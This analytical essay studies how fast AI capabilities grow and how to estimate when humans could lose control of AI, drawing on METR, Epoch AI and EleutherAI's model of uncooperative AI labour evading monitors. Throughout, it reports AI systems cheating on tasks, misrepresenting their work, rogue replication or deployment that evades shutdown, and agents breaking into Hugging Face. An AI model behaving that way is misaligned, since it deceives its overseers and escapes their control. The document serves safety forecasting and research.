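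Newer models have already exceeded the ceiling of a single S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025. The best horizons then were at most about two hours, and an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the ceiling can't be much above four hours. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, puts GPT-5.2 at about six hours at the end of 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 in early 2026. METR's switch to a new set of tasks explains part of the jump, but the switch raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55 percent. Clark's list also shows no slowing through 2025. The best horizon grew between 8-fold and 10-fold each year, from 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and six hours in 2025. At 30 percent a year, it would have reached only 66 seconds by 2025.

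The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast matches METR's until July 2026 and flattens only afterwards, when METR no longer had reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR's November update found some abilities still improving exponentially, which counts against a general plateau. But the argument that steady growth may depend on new breakthroughs doesn't rely on the fitted dates, and fitting a curve to past horizons can't show when the next breakthrough will come.

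### The speed-up of 2024

Other data show growth speeding up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. If the index now rises by about 15 points a year, it rose by about 8 points a year in those two years. Epoch AI also finds that METR's time horizon trend sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

The earlier slope is less certain than the later one. The 95 percent interval for GPT-4's score in March 2023 is 18 points wide, from about 115 to 133, which is more than two years' progress at the old pace. GPT-5.2's interval is 8 points wide. The date of the change, April 2024, is also approximate. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, but the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out five months after that date.

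The index shows one kink with a roughly straight line on each side, whereas continuing acceleration would make growth faster every year. A single kink fits a new technique adding to the old ones, which is how Ge and colleagues interpret the arrival of reasoning. They expect gains from the technique to run out, and the kink is consistent with that. A forecaster who expects growth to keep accelerating needs to identify a self-reinforcing mechanism.

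### How AI research could feed on itself

The reason usually given for expecting the rate to rise is that AI could do AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI could do all of that research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software again, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

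They illustrate the balance with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two copies write in three months, and the one after that takes 18, which four copies write in 4.5 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out.

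Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5. The first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1 months, and all the later ones would fit within eight months of the start. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but the number of researchers doubles each time, so the doublings get faster only if the papers needed for each one grow by less than a factor of two.

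Eth and Davidson express this as a single number, r, which is how many times the software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so growth is exponential when r is 1, accelerates when r is above 1, and slows when r is below 1.

If software improves as total research raised to the power r, and AI does research in proportion to how good the software is, then growth follows dA/dt = g × A^(2 − 1/r). The exponent of 1.5 in the accelerating curve therefore corresponds to r = 2. The next table applies other values of r to a curve that starts at 30 percent a year.

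| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Exponent | Result of starting at 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 0.57 | 5.8-fold after ten years |
| 1 | the same | 1 | 14-fold after ten years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.17 | 31-fold after ten years, no finite value after 23 |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.47 | no finite value after 8.0 years |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 1.67 | no finite value after 5.7 years |

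To estimate r before AI does all the research, Eth and Davidson used the record of human researchers. They compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it is 0.8, for linear programming 1.1, for learning to play games from less data 1.6, and for a type of logic problem 3.5. Algorithms in general give about 4, because the typical family improved 28 percent a year while the number of programmers grew about 7 percent. Eth and Davidson place little weight on that last figure. (The 28 percent is also another rate that a hurried reader could mistake for growth in AI capability.)

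These estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and most of the new abilities that better software brings. Eth and Davidson think correcting each omission could double r, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. Both adjustments are judgments, and both raise r. Without them, the image-recognition range includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down.

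The strongest objection is that past gains came while researchers' supply of chips was growing fast, so r might be lower with a fixed supply. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. There is no good public evidence on whether experiments must grow this way.

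Even with r below 1, progress would still be fast in the first years. Eth and Davidson suppose that a workforce of millions of AI researchers would cut the software's doubling time to about a month. With r at 0.7, the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. The initial speed therefore matters as much as r for anyone trying to keep up in that year. Neither is closely related to a 30 percent rate measured before automation.

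### How much of the research AI does now

Eth and Davidson's argument applies after full automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) examines how close that is. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not independent support for their model.

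Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code approved at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI systems have also beaten human experts on one AI safety problem. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

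They take their values of r, 1.2 to 1.9, from estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, and a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. But they list several possible obstacles. Training runs can take three months or more, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace, and people may have to keep doing some tasks that AI finds hard. There is little evidence on how much these obstacles would slow progress, and they conclude only that an explosion is consistent with what is known.

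OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that doing well on benchmarks doesn't always mean a system makes people more productive.

Research that needs new ideas may be harder still for AI. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, summarised in MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), AI agents had six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the central questions from two unpublished research papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, failed to abandon approaches that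 weren't working and drifted from their instructions. A company can therefore have AI write four-fifths of its code while people supply most of the ideas. The shares that Chan and colleagues report don't measure how much faster the research goes.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate that speed and compare it with the speed needed for progress to keep accelerating on its own. In their model, better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps it find improvements. The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of discovery from a 1 percent improvement in algorithms. If the two elasticities add up to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating even when staff and computing power stop growing. If they add up to 0.7, growth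 slows unless those inputs keep rising.

AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. By that calculation, progress still falls short of the threshold, though the figure has been rising. They call the estimate back-of-the-envelope, and it relies on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI. It also allows for the possibility that AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work.

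### The AI Futures Model and its changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project has built many of these effects into one model. It predicts the date of the "Automated Coder", when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then simulates how quickly AI takes over the rest of AI research. In the model, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and progress speeds up as AI automates more of the work. The model does not assume a fixed percentage growth in capability.

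The forecasts have moved in both directions. When the model came out at the end of December 2025, it put the milestone years later than the *AI 2027* scenario had. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026) explains that METR's new task set and newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed the time horizon growing faster than they had assumed. He cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon (at 80 percent success) that an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. This second change was a judgment about how much capability the milestone requires, not about the growth rate.

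In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon one needs. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which has risen 10-fold for every 15 points on the index. The other, which the forecasters trust most, uses how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. At 30 percent a year, the same increase would take 11 years.

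Today's speed-up is the least reliable of the three numbers. A METR study found a speed of 1.04 to 1.2 times normal, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the estimate from 21 months to 33. The doubling time is based partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up, and the forecasters suspect those estimates are too high.

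All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The August version also allows for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, and the forecasters suspect they have missed other steps like it. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60 percent. All of these dates assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

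### Testing forecasts on the past

A forecaster can test a method by applying it to only the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. Ho and colleagues did this with their Rosetta Stone scale, extending the trend from September 2024, and the forecast was slightly too low. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out that month, so the data contained almost nothing about reasoning models.

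The same exercise on the Epoch Capabilities Index produces a larger error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. At the earlier pace of about 8 points a year, the best model in November 2025 would have scored about 141. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month. The 13-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the earlier pace.

METR's first published rate allows a stricter test, since nobody could have adjusted it to fit later results. In March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of 59 minutes, and METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 3.2 hours a year later. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval, 5 hours, exceeded the prediction. Growth of 30 percent a year would have given 77 minutes.

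Those forecasts all assumed steady progress, and all were too low. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that assumes AI will speed up its own development, was too high. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, up from the figure of about 65 percent it had used that April. Part of the rise may reflect a change in method, because the group dropped some older predictions from the comparison. The group is also grading its own scenario. Still, progress since 2024 has been faster than the old trends predicted and slower than in a scenario where AI research rapidly speeds itself up.

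None of these tests covers more than about 18 months, but a forecast at 30 percent a year usually has to cover a decade. After 18 months, the slowing, constant and accelerating curves that start at 30 percent have reached 1.44, 1.48 and 1.55 times the starting level. A forecaster could pass such a test with any of them and still be wrong about year ten by a factor of three, or by far more if growth accelerates.

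## Calculating when control could be lost

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster has to decide what level of capability would be dangerous. The simplest method picks a multiple of today's capability, K, and assumes that people lose control when AI reaches it. Capability after t years is (1 + g)^t times today's. Setting that equal to K and taking logarithms gives

t = ln K / ln(1 + g)

If people would lose control of AI ten times as capable as today's, K is 10. At 30 percent growth a year, AI reaches that level in 8.8 years. At 3.3-fold growth a year, METR's original estimate for the length of tasks AI can complete, it takes 1.9 years.

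### A fixed danger level

The table gives the wait in years for other values of K and other growth rates.

| Growth per year | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 | 12.6 | 25.3 | 37.9 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 | 17.6 | 26.3 |
| 40% | 2.1 | 6.8 | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| 228% | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 700% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The formula uses the logarithm of K, so even a large error in K has a limited effect on the wait. Doubling K adds one doubling time, which is 2.6 years at 30 percent growth and seven months at 228 percent. An error in the growth rate usually matters more, because the published rates are far apart. With K at 10, the wait is 8.8 years at 30 percent and 1.1 years at 700 percent. At 228 percent, K would have to be about 34,000 for the wait to be 8.8 years.

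K and the growth rate must also use the same measure. If capability rises with task length to the power 0.22, then 228 percent annual growth in task length equals 30 percent annual growth in capability, and a 34,000-fold rise in task length equals a tenfold rise in capability. Using either measure for both K and the growth rate gives 8.8 years. Combining K = 10 for capability with 228 percent growth in task length gives 1.9 years, which is wrong under that assumption.

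METR used a version of this method in late 2025 to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two events that could lead to AI taking over. One was AI making AI researchers more than ten times faster. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources to run independently of people and evade attempts to shut them down. METR did not state the time horizon at which either would become possible, but judged that 20 hours was still too short. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR extrapolated the trend many times, varying the growth rate and the starting point, and took a value near the top of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because this was below 20 hours, METR considered the risk from the next six months of development very low unless the trend broke.

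Dividing 20 hours by 2 hours 42 minutes shows that K was at least 7.4. A horizon that doubles every four months would reach 20 hours in about a year, one that doubles every seven months would take 20 months, and one that grows 30 percent a year would take 7.6 years. A minimum for K gives only the earliest possible date, but that can be enough to decide whether to go ahead with the next model.

METR's worst case left little margin. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, although it came from another company and METR had changed its task set by then. In June, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the agents AI companies use internally were able to launch a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents works on its own without people knowing, and had a motive to do so. This is a much smaller event than rogue replication. A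 forecaster who counts it as losing control would set K at about 1, and one who counts only a permanent loss would set K much higher.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given time horizon also imply growth rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that began in April, when the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is growth of about 220 percent a year, and eight hours by 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight at some point in 2030 requires growth of 24 to 33 percent a year. This is one of the few published forecasts that implies growth near 30 percent. However, the two medians come from separate questions, and perhaps no single expert expected so sharp a slowdown. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate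 predictions, expected eight hours by 2028.

### When control improves too

A fixed K assumes that safeguards never get better. Suppose instead that people's ability to control AI grows at a rate c. The danger then depends on the ratio of capability to control, and K is the factor by which that ratio has to rise before people lose control:

t = ln K / ln((1 + g) / (1 + c))

If capability grows 30 percent a year and control grows 20 percent, the ratio of capability to control rises by 8.3 percent a year and takes 29 years to grow tenfold. If control also grows 30 percent, the ratio stays constant. The table gives the years until the ratio grows tenfold.

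| Growth of control per year | Capability grows 30% a year | Capability grows 228% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 14 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 29 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 59 | 2.4 |
| 30% | never | 2.5 |
| 200% | never | 26 |

Improving control by 20 percent a year delays the tenfold gap by 20 years if capability grows 30 percent a year, and by about four months if it grows 228 percent. At 30 percent growth, the estimate is very sensitive to the difference between the two rates. The gap would open in 24 years if control improved 18 percent a year, and in 36 years if it improved 22 percent. Nobody can measure either rate to within two percentage points, so when the rates are close, the formula shows only that the danger is far off or may never come.

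Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the capability-control gap as a difference:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the capacity of AI systems to do things that have serious consequences. C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI systems. Subtracting one from the other requires measuring both in the same units, and Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure. They treat G as a way to organise questions, not as a quantity to calculate.

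They also warn that a widening gap doesn't show that people are losing control, because safeguards may still have a margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The difference between capability and control can even widen while control is growing at a faster rate. Suppose capability starts at 10 and grows 30 percent a year, while control starts at 2 and grows 40 percent. After a year they are at 13 and 2.8, so the difference has widened from 8 to 10.2, but the ratio has fallen from 5 to about 4.6. The difference would keep widening until about year 18, and control would overtake capability in about year 22.

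### Why nobody has measured K or the growth of control

K is unknown partly because people have never lost control of AI in the strict sense, so there is no past case in which to measure the system's capability. K also varies with a system's access and safeguards, so one value can't fit every company. METR had to argue from indirect evidence, noting that agents that solved hour-long programming problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

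Control is even harder to measure because it consists of many activities that improve at different speeds. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, cites a parallel in cybersecurity. Over a decade, the share of break-ins that organisations detected themselves stayed at about 43 percent, while the time taken to notice a break-in fell from about 205 days to 11, an improvement of 34 percent a year. The growth rate of control could therefore be put at 0 or 34 percent a year, depending on the measure. Measuring oversight of AI is also difficult because the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch cannot be calculated without knowing how much they miss. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists estimating how likely the best control strategies are to succeed as research still to be done.

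There may also be no single capability threshold at which humans lose control. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the risk of catastrophe, including loss of control, as building up gradually. Part of the risk, the "state hazard", grows with every month that a model of a given capability is in use. Another part, the "step hazard", grows with every gain in capability, because developers don't yet know the properties of the new model. In the paper's model, safety research lowers both hazards at every later capability level.

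Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of losing control and each doubling of capability carries a 2 percent chance. A tenfold rise in capability is 3.3 doublings, so the risk from training new models is about 6.5 percent at any speed. The risk from use is 8.4 percent if the rise takes 8.8 years, as it would at 30 percent a year, and 1.9 percent if it takes 1.9 years. Slower growth is therefore more dangerous before counting safety research. But it also gives researchers 8.8 years instead of 1.9 to reduce both risks, and whether that outweighs the longer exposure depends on how productive they are.

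### EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI

David Johnston's 2026 model for EleutherAI describes the workforce that builds AI, which consists of people and, increasingly, AI systems. Johnston calls AI labour cooperative when it helps people oversee and correct the next generation of models. Uncooperative labour produces successors that are harder to oversee and more likely to do the same. The model tracks the uncooperative share of all AI labour and does not set a danger level. If that share grew large, people would be relying for oversight on systems that undermine it.

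Johnston counts behaviour as uncooperative if a more mature audit, applied later to the same model, would flag it. The count is by task, so a model that misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks is 5 percent uncooperative. Companies' monitoring and tests suggest that misbehaviour is observed in around 2.5 percent of tasks. Johnston guesses that monitors notice about half of it, so the calculation starts with an uncooperative share of 5 percent.

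Uncooperative labour comes from two sources. The first is "leakage", the accidental production of uncooperative AI by people and cooperative AI, for example through a badly designed training task. The second is self-propagation, in which uncooperative AI passes on its own tendencies. Monitoring and fixing remove some of the total. With Johnston's central settings, the amount produced at any time is

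(1 − f) × (k × (human labour + cooperative AI labour) + uncooperative AI labour)

Here k is the leakage rate, 0.062, and f is the fraction of misbehaviour that people have both noticed and fixed, about 0.28 today.

Johnston estimates that AI currently speeds up AI development by about 20 percent, so there are 5 units of human labour for every unit of AI labour. The AI unit splits into 0.95 cooperative and 0.05 uncooperative. Leakage is 0.062 times the 5.95 units of human and cooperative AI labour, or 0.37. Self-propagation adds 0.05, for a total of 0.42. Fixing removes 28 percent of that and leaves 0.30. All labour together produces about 5.9 units, so the uncooperative share is 5.1 percent, almost unchanged from 5 percent.

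Now suppose AI labour has grown so much that human labour is negligible. Leakage is only 0.059 per unit of AI labour, but self-propagation still adds 0.05, and 0.078 remains after fixing. That is 8 percent of a total just under 1. The uncooperative share of new work is above the existing share, so the existing share rises, and self-propagation rises with it. In this model, human labour dilutes the uncooperative work, and this protection fades as AI takes over.

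Johnston also models monitoring as a race between two stocks. The first is the known problems that people and cooperative AI have found, some fixed and some not. The second, which Johnston calls evasion, consists of ways for misbehaviour to go unnoticed. Evasion grows because larger and more automated systems are harder to check, and because uncooperative AI develops ways to hide. Johnston assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as effective at evasion as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring.

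The model measures time by growth in AI labour instead of in years. Johnston's central estimate is that AI labour doubles every five months, or 2.4 doublings a year. This estimate lies between two imperfect indicators. Revenue at leading AI companies suggests a doubling about every seven months, and computing power combined with better algorithms suggests a doubling every three to four months.

### The model's results and its author's doubts

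AI labour equals human labour after about 2.3 doublings, or about a year, but nothing special happens at that point. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10 percent roughly 1.4 years later, when AI labour is about ten times human labour. Johnston treats 10 percent as the start of high risk, while admitting that the line is somewhat arbitrary. The share then levels off at about 25 percent. Solving the published equations for that plateau shows that monitors would by then notice only about a third of misbehaviour, compared with half today.

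Because most of the inputs are uncertain, Johnston also ran the model on several hundred random combinations of values for seven of them. In 35 percent of these runs, the uncooperative share never reaches 10 percent. Of the runs where it ends above 20 percent, half pass 20 percent by the time AI labour is ten times human labour. The fastest quarter pass it within about five months of parity, and the slowest quarter take more than three years.

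The central path would stay under 10 percent if leakage were half the estimate, if uncooperative AI were about 30 percent worse at spreading than cooperative AI, if there were three times as much monitoring, or if people fixed known problems about six times faster. But faster fixing alone can't push the share below about 8 percent, because people can fix only the problems they have noticed. Small changes to the central settings in the other direction lead to a full takeover, according to EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language guide to the model.

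Johnston doubts these results for several reasons. The model assumes that all of today's misbehaviour can spread itself, which is not true now but is expected to become more true. If only a tenth of it spreads, the uncooperative share ends near 1.5 percent. The model also keeps the leakage rate constant, although it could rise as AI systems pursue more ambitious goals. Some inputs have almost no evidence behind them, and Johnston sees no strong reason why the evasion advantage should be 2 instead of 10. The model becomes less reliable once the uncooperative share passes 10 percent, because uncooperative AI might then attack the cooperative side instead of just hiding from it.

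Opportunities for uncooperative AI to spread could also come in bursts. Even a temporary advantage for uncooperative AI might lead to permanent loss of control, and temporary advantages for the cooperative side add little safety to offset that risk. When Johnston let leakage and self-propagation vary over time, the share of worlds that ended well fell from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent, depending on how large the swings were.

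### Converting the model to 30 percent a year

The model measures its stages in doublings of AI labour, so applying it to slower growth seems to require only a longer timeline. Growth of 30 percent a year is 0.38 doublings a year instead of 2.4, so every stage takes 6.3 times as long.

| Stage on the central path | AI labour as a multiple of human labour | Years from now at 2.4 doublings a year | Years from now at 30% a year |
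|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Uncooperative share passes 10% | 10 | 2.4 | 14.9 |
| Uncooperative share passes 20% | thousands | about 6 or more | about 38 or more |

AI labour has to grow tenfold between parity and the 10 percent line, which takes 8.8 years, as in the threshold formula. The dates also depend on the starting point. Anthropic's staff report that AI makes them 50 percent more productive, which Johnston reduces to 20 percent because developers tend to overstate the benefit. If 50 percent were right, parity would be one doubling away, or 2.6 years at 30 percent growth. The table assumes that AI labour itself grows 30 percent a year, so 30 percent growth in test scores or task length would not justify these dates.

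The model can be adjusted for a different pace of AI development by changing only the dates if, and only if, nothing in it depends on calendar time. In Johnston's model, the growth of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour shares a common factor, the overall pace of AI development. Dividing the change in the uncooperative share by the growth of total AI labour cancels that factor, so fast and slow development follow the same path at different speeds. Johnston points out that anything that depended on calendar time would not cancel.

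How fast people fix problems probably does depend partly on calendar time. Johnston estimated the rate from five reports that Anthropic published with its models, in which known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. Dividing the five-month doubling time of AI labour by that half-life gives a fix rate of about 1.27 (the half-life is slightly under four months). At 30 percent growth a year, AI labour would double every 32 months. If people still halved known misbehaviour every four months, the fix rate would be about 8. That is 6.3 times Johnston's figure, and roughly the increase needed in the model to stay under 10 percent.

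So at 30 percent growth, the uncooperative share might never pass the high-risk line, whereas it would cross in about 15 years if slower growth only stretched the model's timeline. This is a calculation from the published figures, not Johnston's own result. The margin is thin, because a fix rate of 8 in the published equations gives a plateau of almost exactly 10 percent. Faster growth is worse by the same reasoning. If AI labour doubled every three months and the half-life of known problems stayed the same, the fix rate would fall by 40 percent. Johnston found that a fix rate below the central value leads to a full takeover.

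The more hopeful answer rests on two assumptions that could be wrong. The first is that fixing does not slow down when AI labour grows more slowly. If AI systems do most of the fixing, it would slow down, and the dates in the table would be closer to the truth. The second is that leakage is 0.062, a figure Johnston chose to explain today's 5 percent share under rapid growth. If AI labour had been growing 30 percent a year all along, people would have been fixing more per doubling, so leakage would have to be about 0.08 to produce the same share, and the plateau would be roughly 14 or 15 percent. Slowing down from today's pace would therefore help more than discovering that the pace had always been slow.

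### The comparison with *AI 2027*

Johnston compared the model with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which an AI called Agent-4 turns against its developers. Its predecessor, Agent-3, is not actively hostile, but it can't check Agent-4's work well enough to align it. Agent-4 does about seven times as much useful work as Agent-3, or 2.8 doublings, and replaces it within four to six months. At 30 percent growth a year, the same increase would take more than seven years.

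Johnston's EleutherAI model differs from *AI 2027* mainly in leakage. Johnston holds it constant, while in the scenario it jumps as AI becomes much more capable. To imitate the scenario, Johnston raised leakage to 0.9 at about the time Agent-4 appears. With that change, about 25 percent of AI labour was uncooperative when it reached ten times human labour, and almost all of it was uncooperative at a hundred times. Johnston thinks leakage changes too little in the EleutherAI model and too much in the scenario.

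In the version of *AI 2027* that ends well, the developers go back to a design whose reasoning people can read, recruit more safety researchers and slow down. Johnston estimates that growth slows tenfold and safety investment rises tenfold. Slower growth allows more fixing per doubling of AI labour, as it does at 30 percent a year. If the slowdown counts in full and the investment counts as its square root, to allow for diminishing returns, monitoring and fixing become 10 × √10, or about 32, times more effective per doubling. With leakage at 0.9, they would have to become about 30 times more effective to hold the uncooperative share just above 10 percent. Johnston found the match surprising but warned that leakage of 0.8 or 0.99 would give very different answers, and the scenario gives no reason to prefer any of these values.

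### Expert estimates

Another approach is to ask experts when, or whether, people will lose control, but they disagree widely. The 2025 Singapore document quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, in which some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be severe.

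*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people who work on US national security, most of them current or former government officials. The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. If the risk were the same every year, 33 percent over a decade would be about 4 percent a year, and the middle half would run from 1.6 to 13 percent a year.

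Combining these answers with a growth rate gives an estimate of K. Growth of 30 percent a year multiplies capability by 14 in ten years. At that rate, the median answer implies a one-in-three chance that the danger level is less than 14 times today's capability. At METR's original rate, it implies the same chance that the danger level is less than 145,000 times today's task length.

The respondents may have had a fairly mild loss of control in mind. While 87 percent of them gave a chance of 10 percent or more to AI operating outside human control, only 26 percent gave the same chance to AI killing over 10 million people before 2050. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, so people already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, supported the survey.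 The last answers came in on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the survey doesn't reflect that incident.

The same respondents' median estimates were 2032 for AI with human-level ability in every field and 2038 for AI far beyond that level, although 20 of them said the latter would never arrive. On Johnston's central path, the uncooperative share passes 10 percent in about 2029, before either date. Stretching the calendar to match 30 percent growth moves that point to about 2041, after both.

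The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period, under different scenarios for the pace of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

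| By the end of | Slow progress, median expert | Rapid progress, median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the estimate about 12 times higher by 2030 and five times higher by 2050 and 2100. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both attributed this to society having less time to adapt. The figures measure deaths, so they leave out any loss of control that kills few people. They also don't correspond to particular growth rates, though AI that improved only 30 percent a year would probably look more like the slow scenario.

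Individual estimates are often higher. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as putting the chance of losing control in the next few decades "way above 50%" if companies race to build superintelligence without restraint. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near matching people's general abilities, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to take years, if not decades, to match human skills across the board. Mitchell and West could accept Tegmark's estimate and still expect a later date, because his estimate depends on what companies and governments do, while they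 were judging how far AI still has to go.

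## Comparing the growth rate with the time people need to respond

A forecast of when humans could lose control of AI is useful only if people know how long they would need to prevent it. Three years is plenty of time to repair a faulty monitoring system, but the European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. Some researchers argue that rapid AI progress could itself cause people to lose control, even if no AI system tried to escape.

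### The argument from speed

In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, Katja Grace and colleagues compare the problem to stopping a car. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival.) A car travels some distance before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes won't prevent a crash if the obstacle appears too close.

The argument has four premises. AI may cause very rapid change in technology and society. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, so faster change leaves them with less control. Change could become so fast that people have almost no part in what happens. If people aren't involved in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad for them.

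There is strong evidence that AI is changing rapidly, but only weak evidence that society as a whole is. The length of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, while world output still grows about 3 percent a year. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it is unclear whether AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies have. A growth rate for capability mostly describes how quickly new models improve on old ones, not how fast a given model acts. An agent that works much faster than a person would still do so in a year when capability hardly grew, so growth of 30 percent a year wouldn't rule out events too fast for people to follow.

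The time people need to stay in control can shrink. One counterargument on the AI Impacts page is that AI may speed up the detection of problems as well as the problems themselves. OpenAI now uses automated investigators to examine its agents' activity and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. However, software can speed up the search for a fault much more easily than it can speed up a parliamentary debate.

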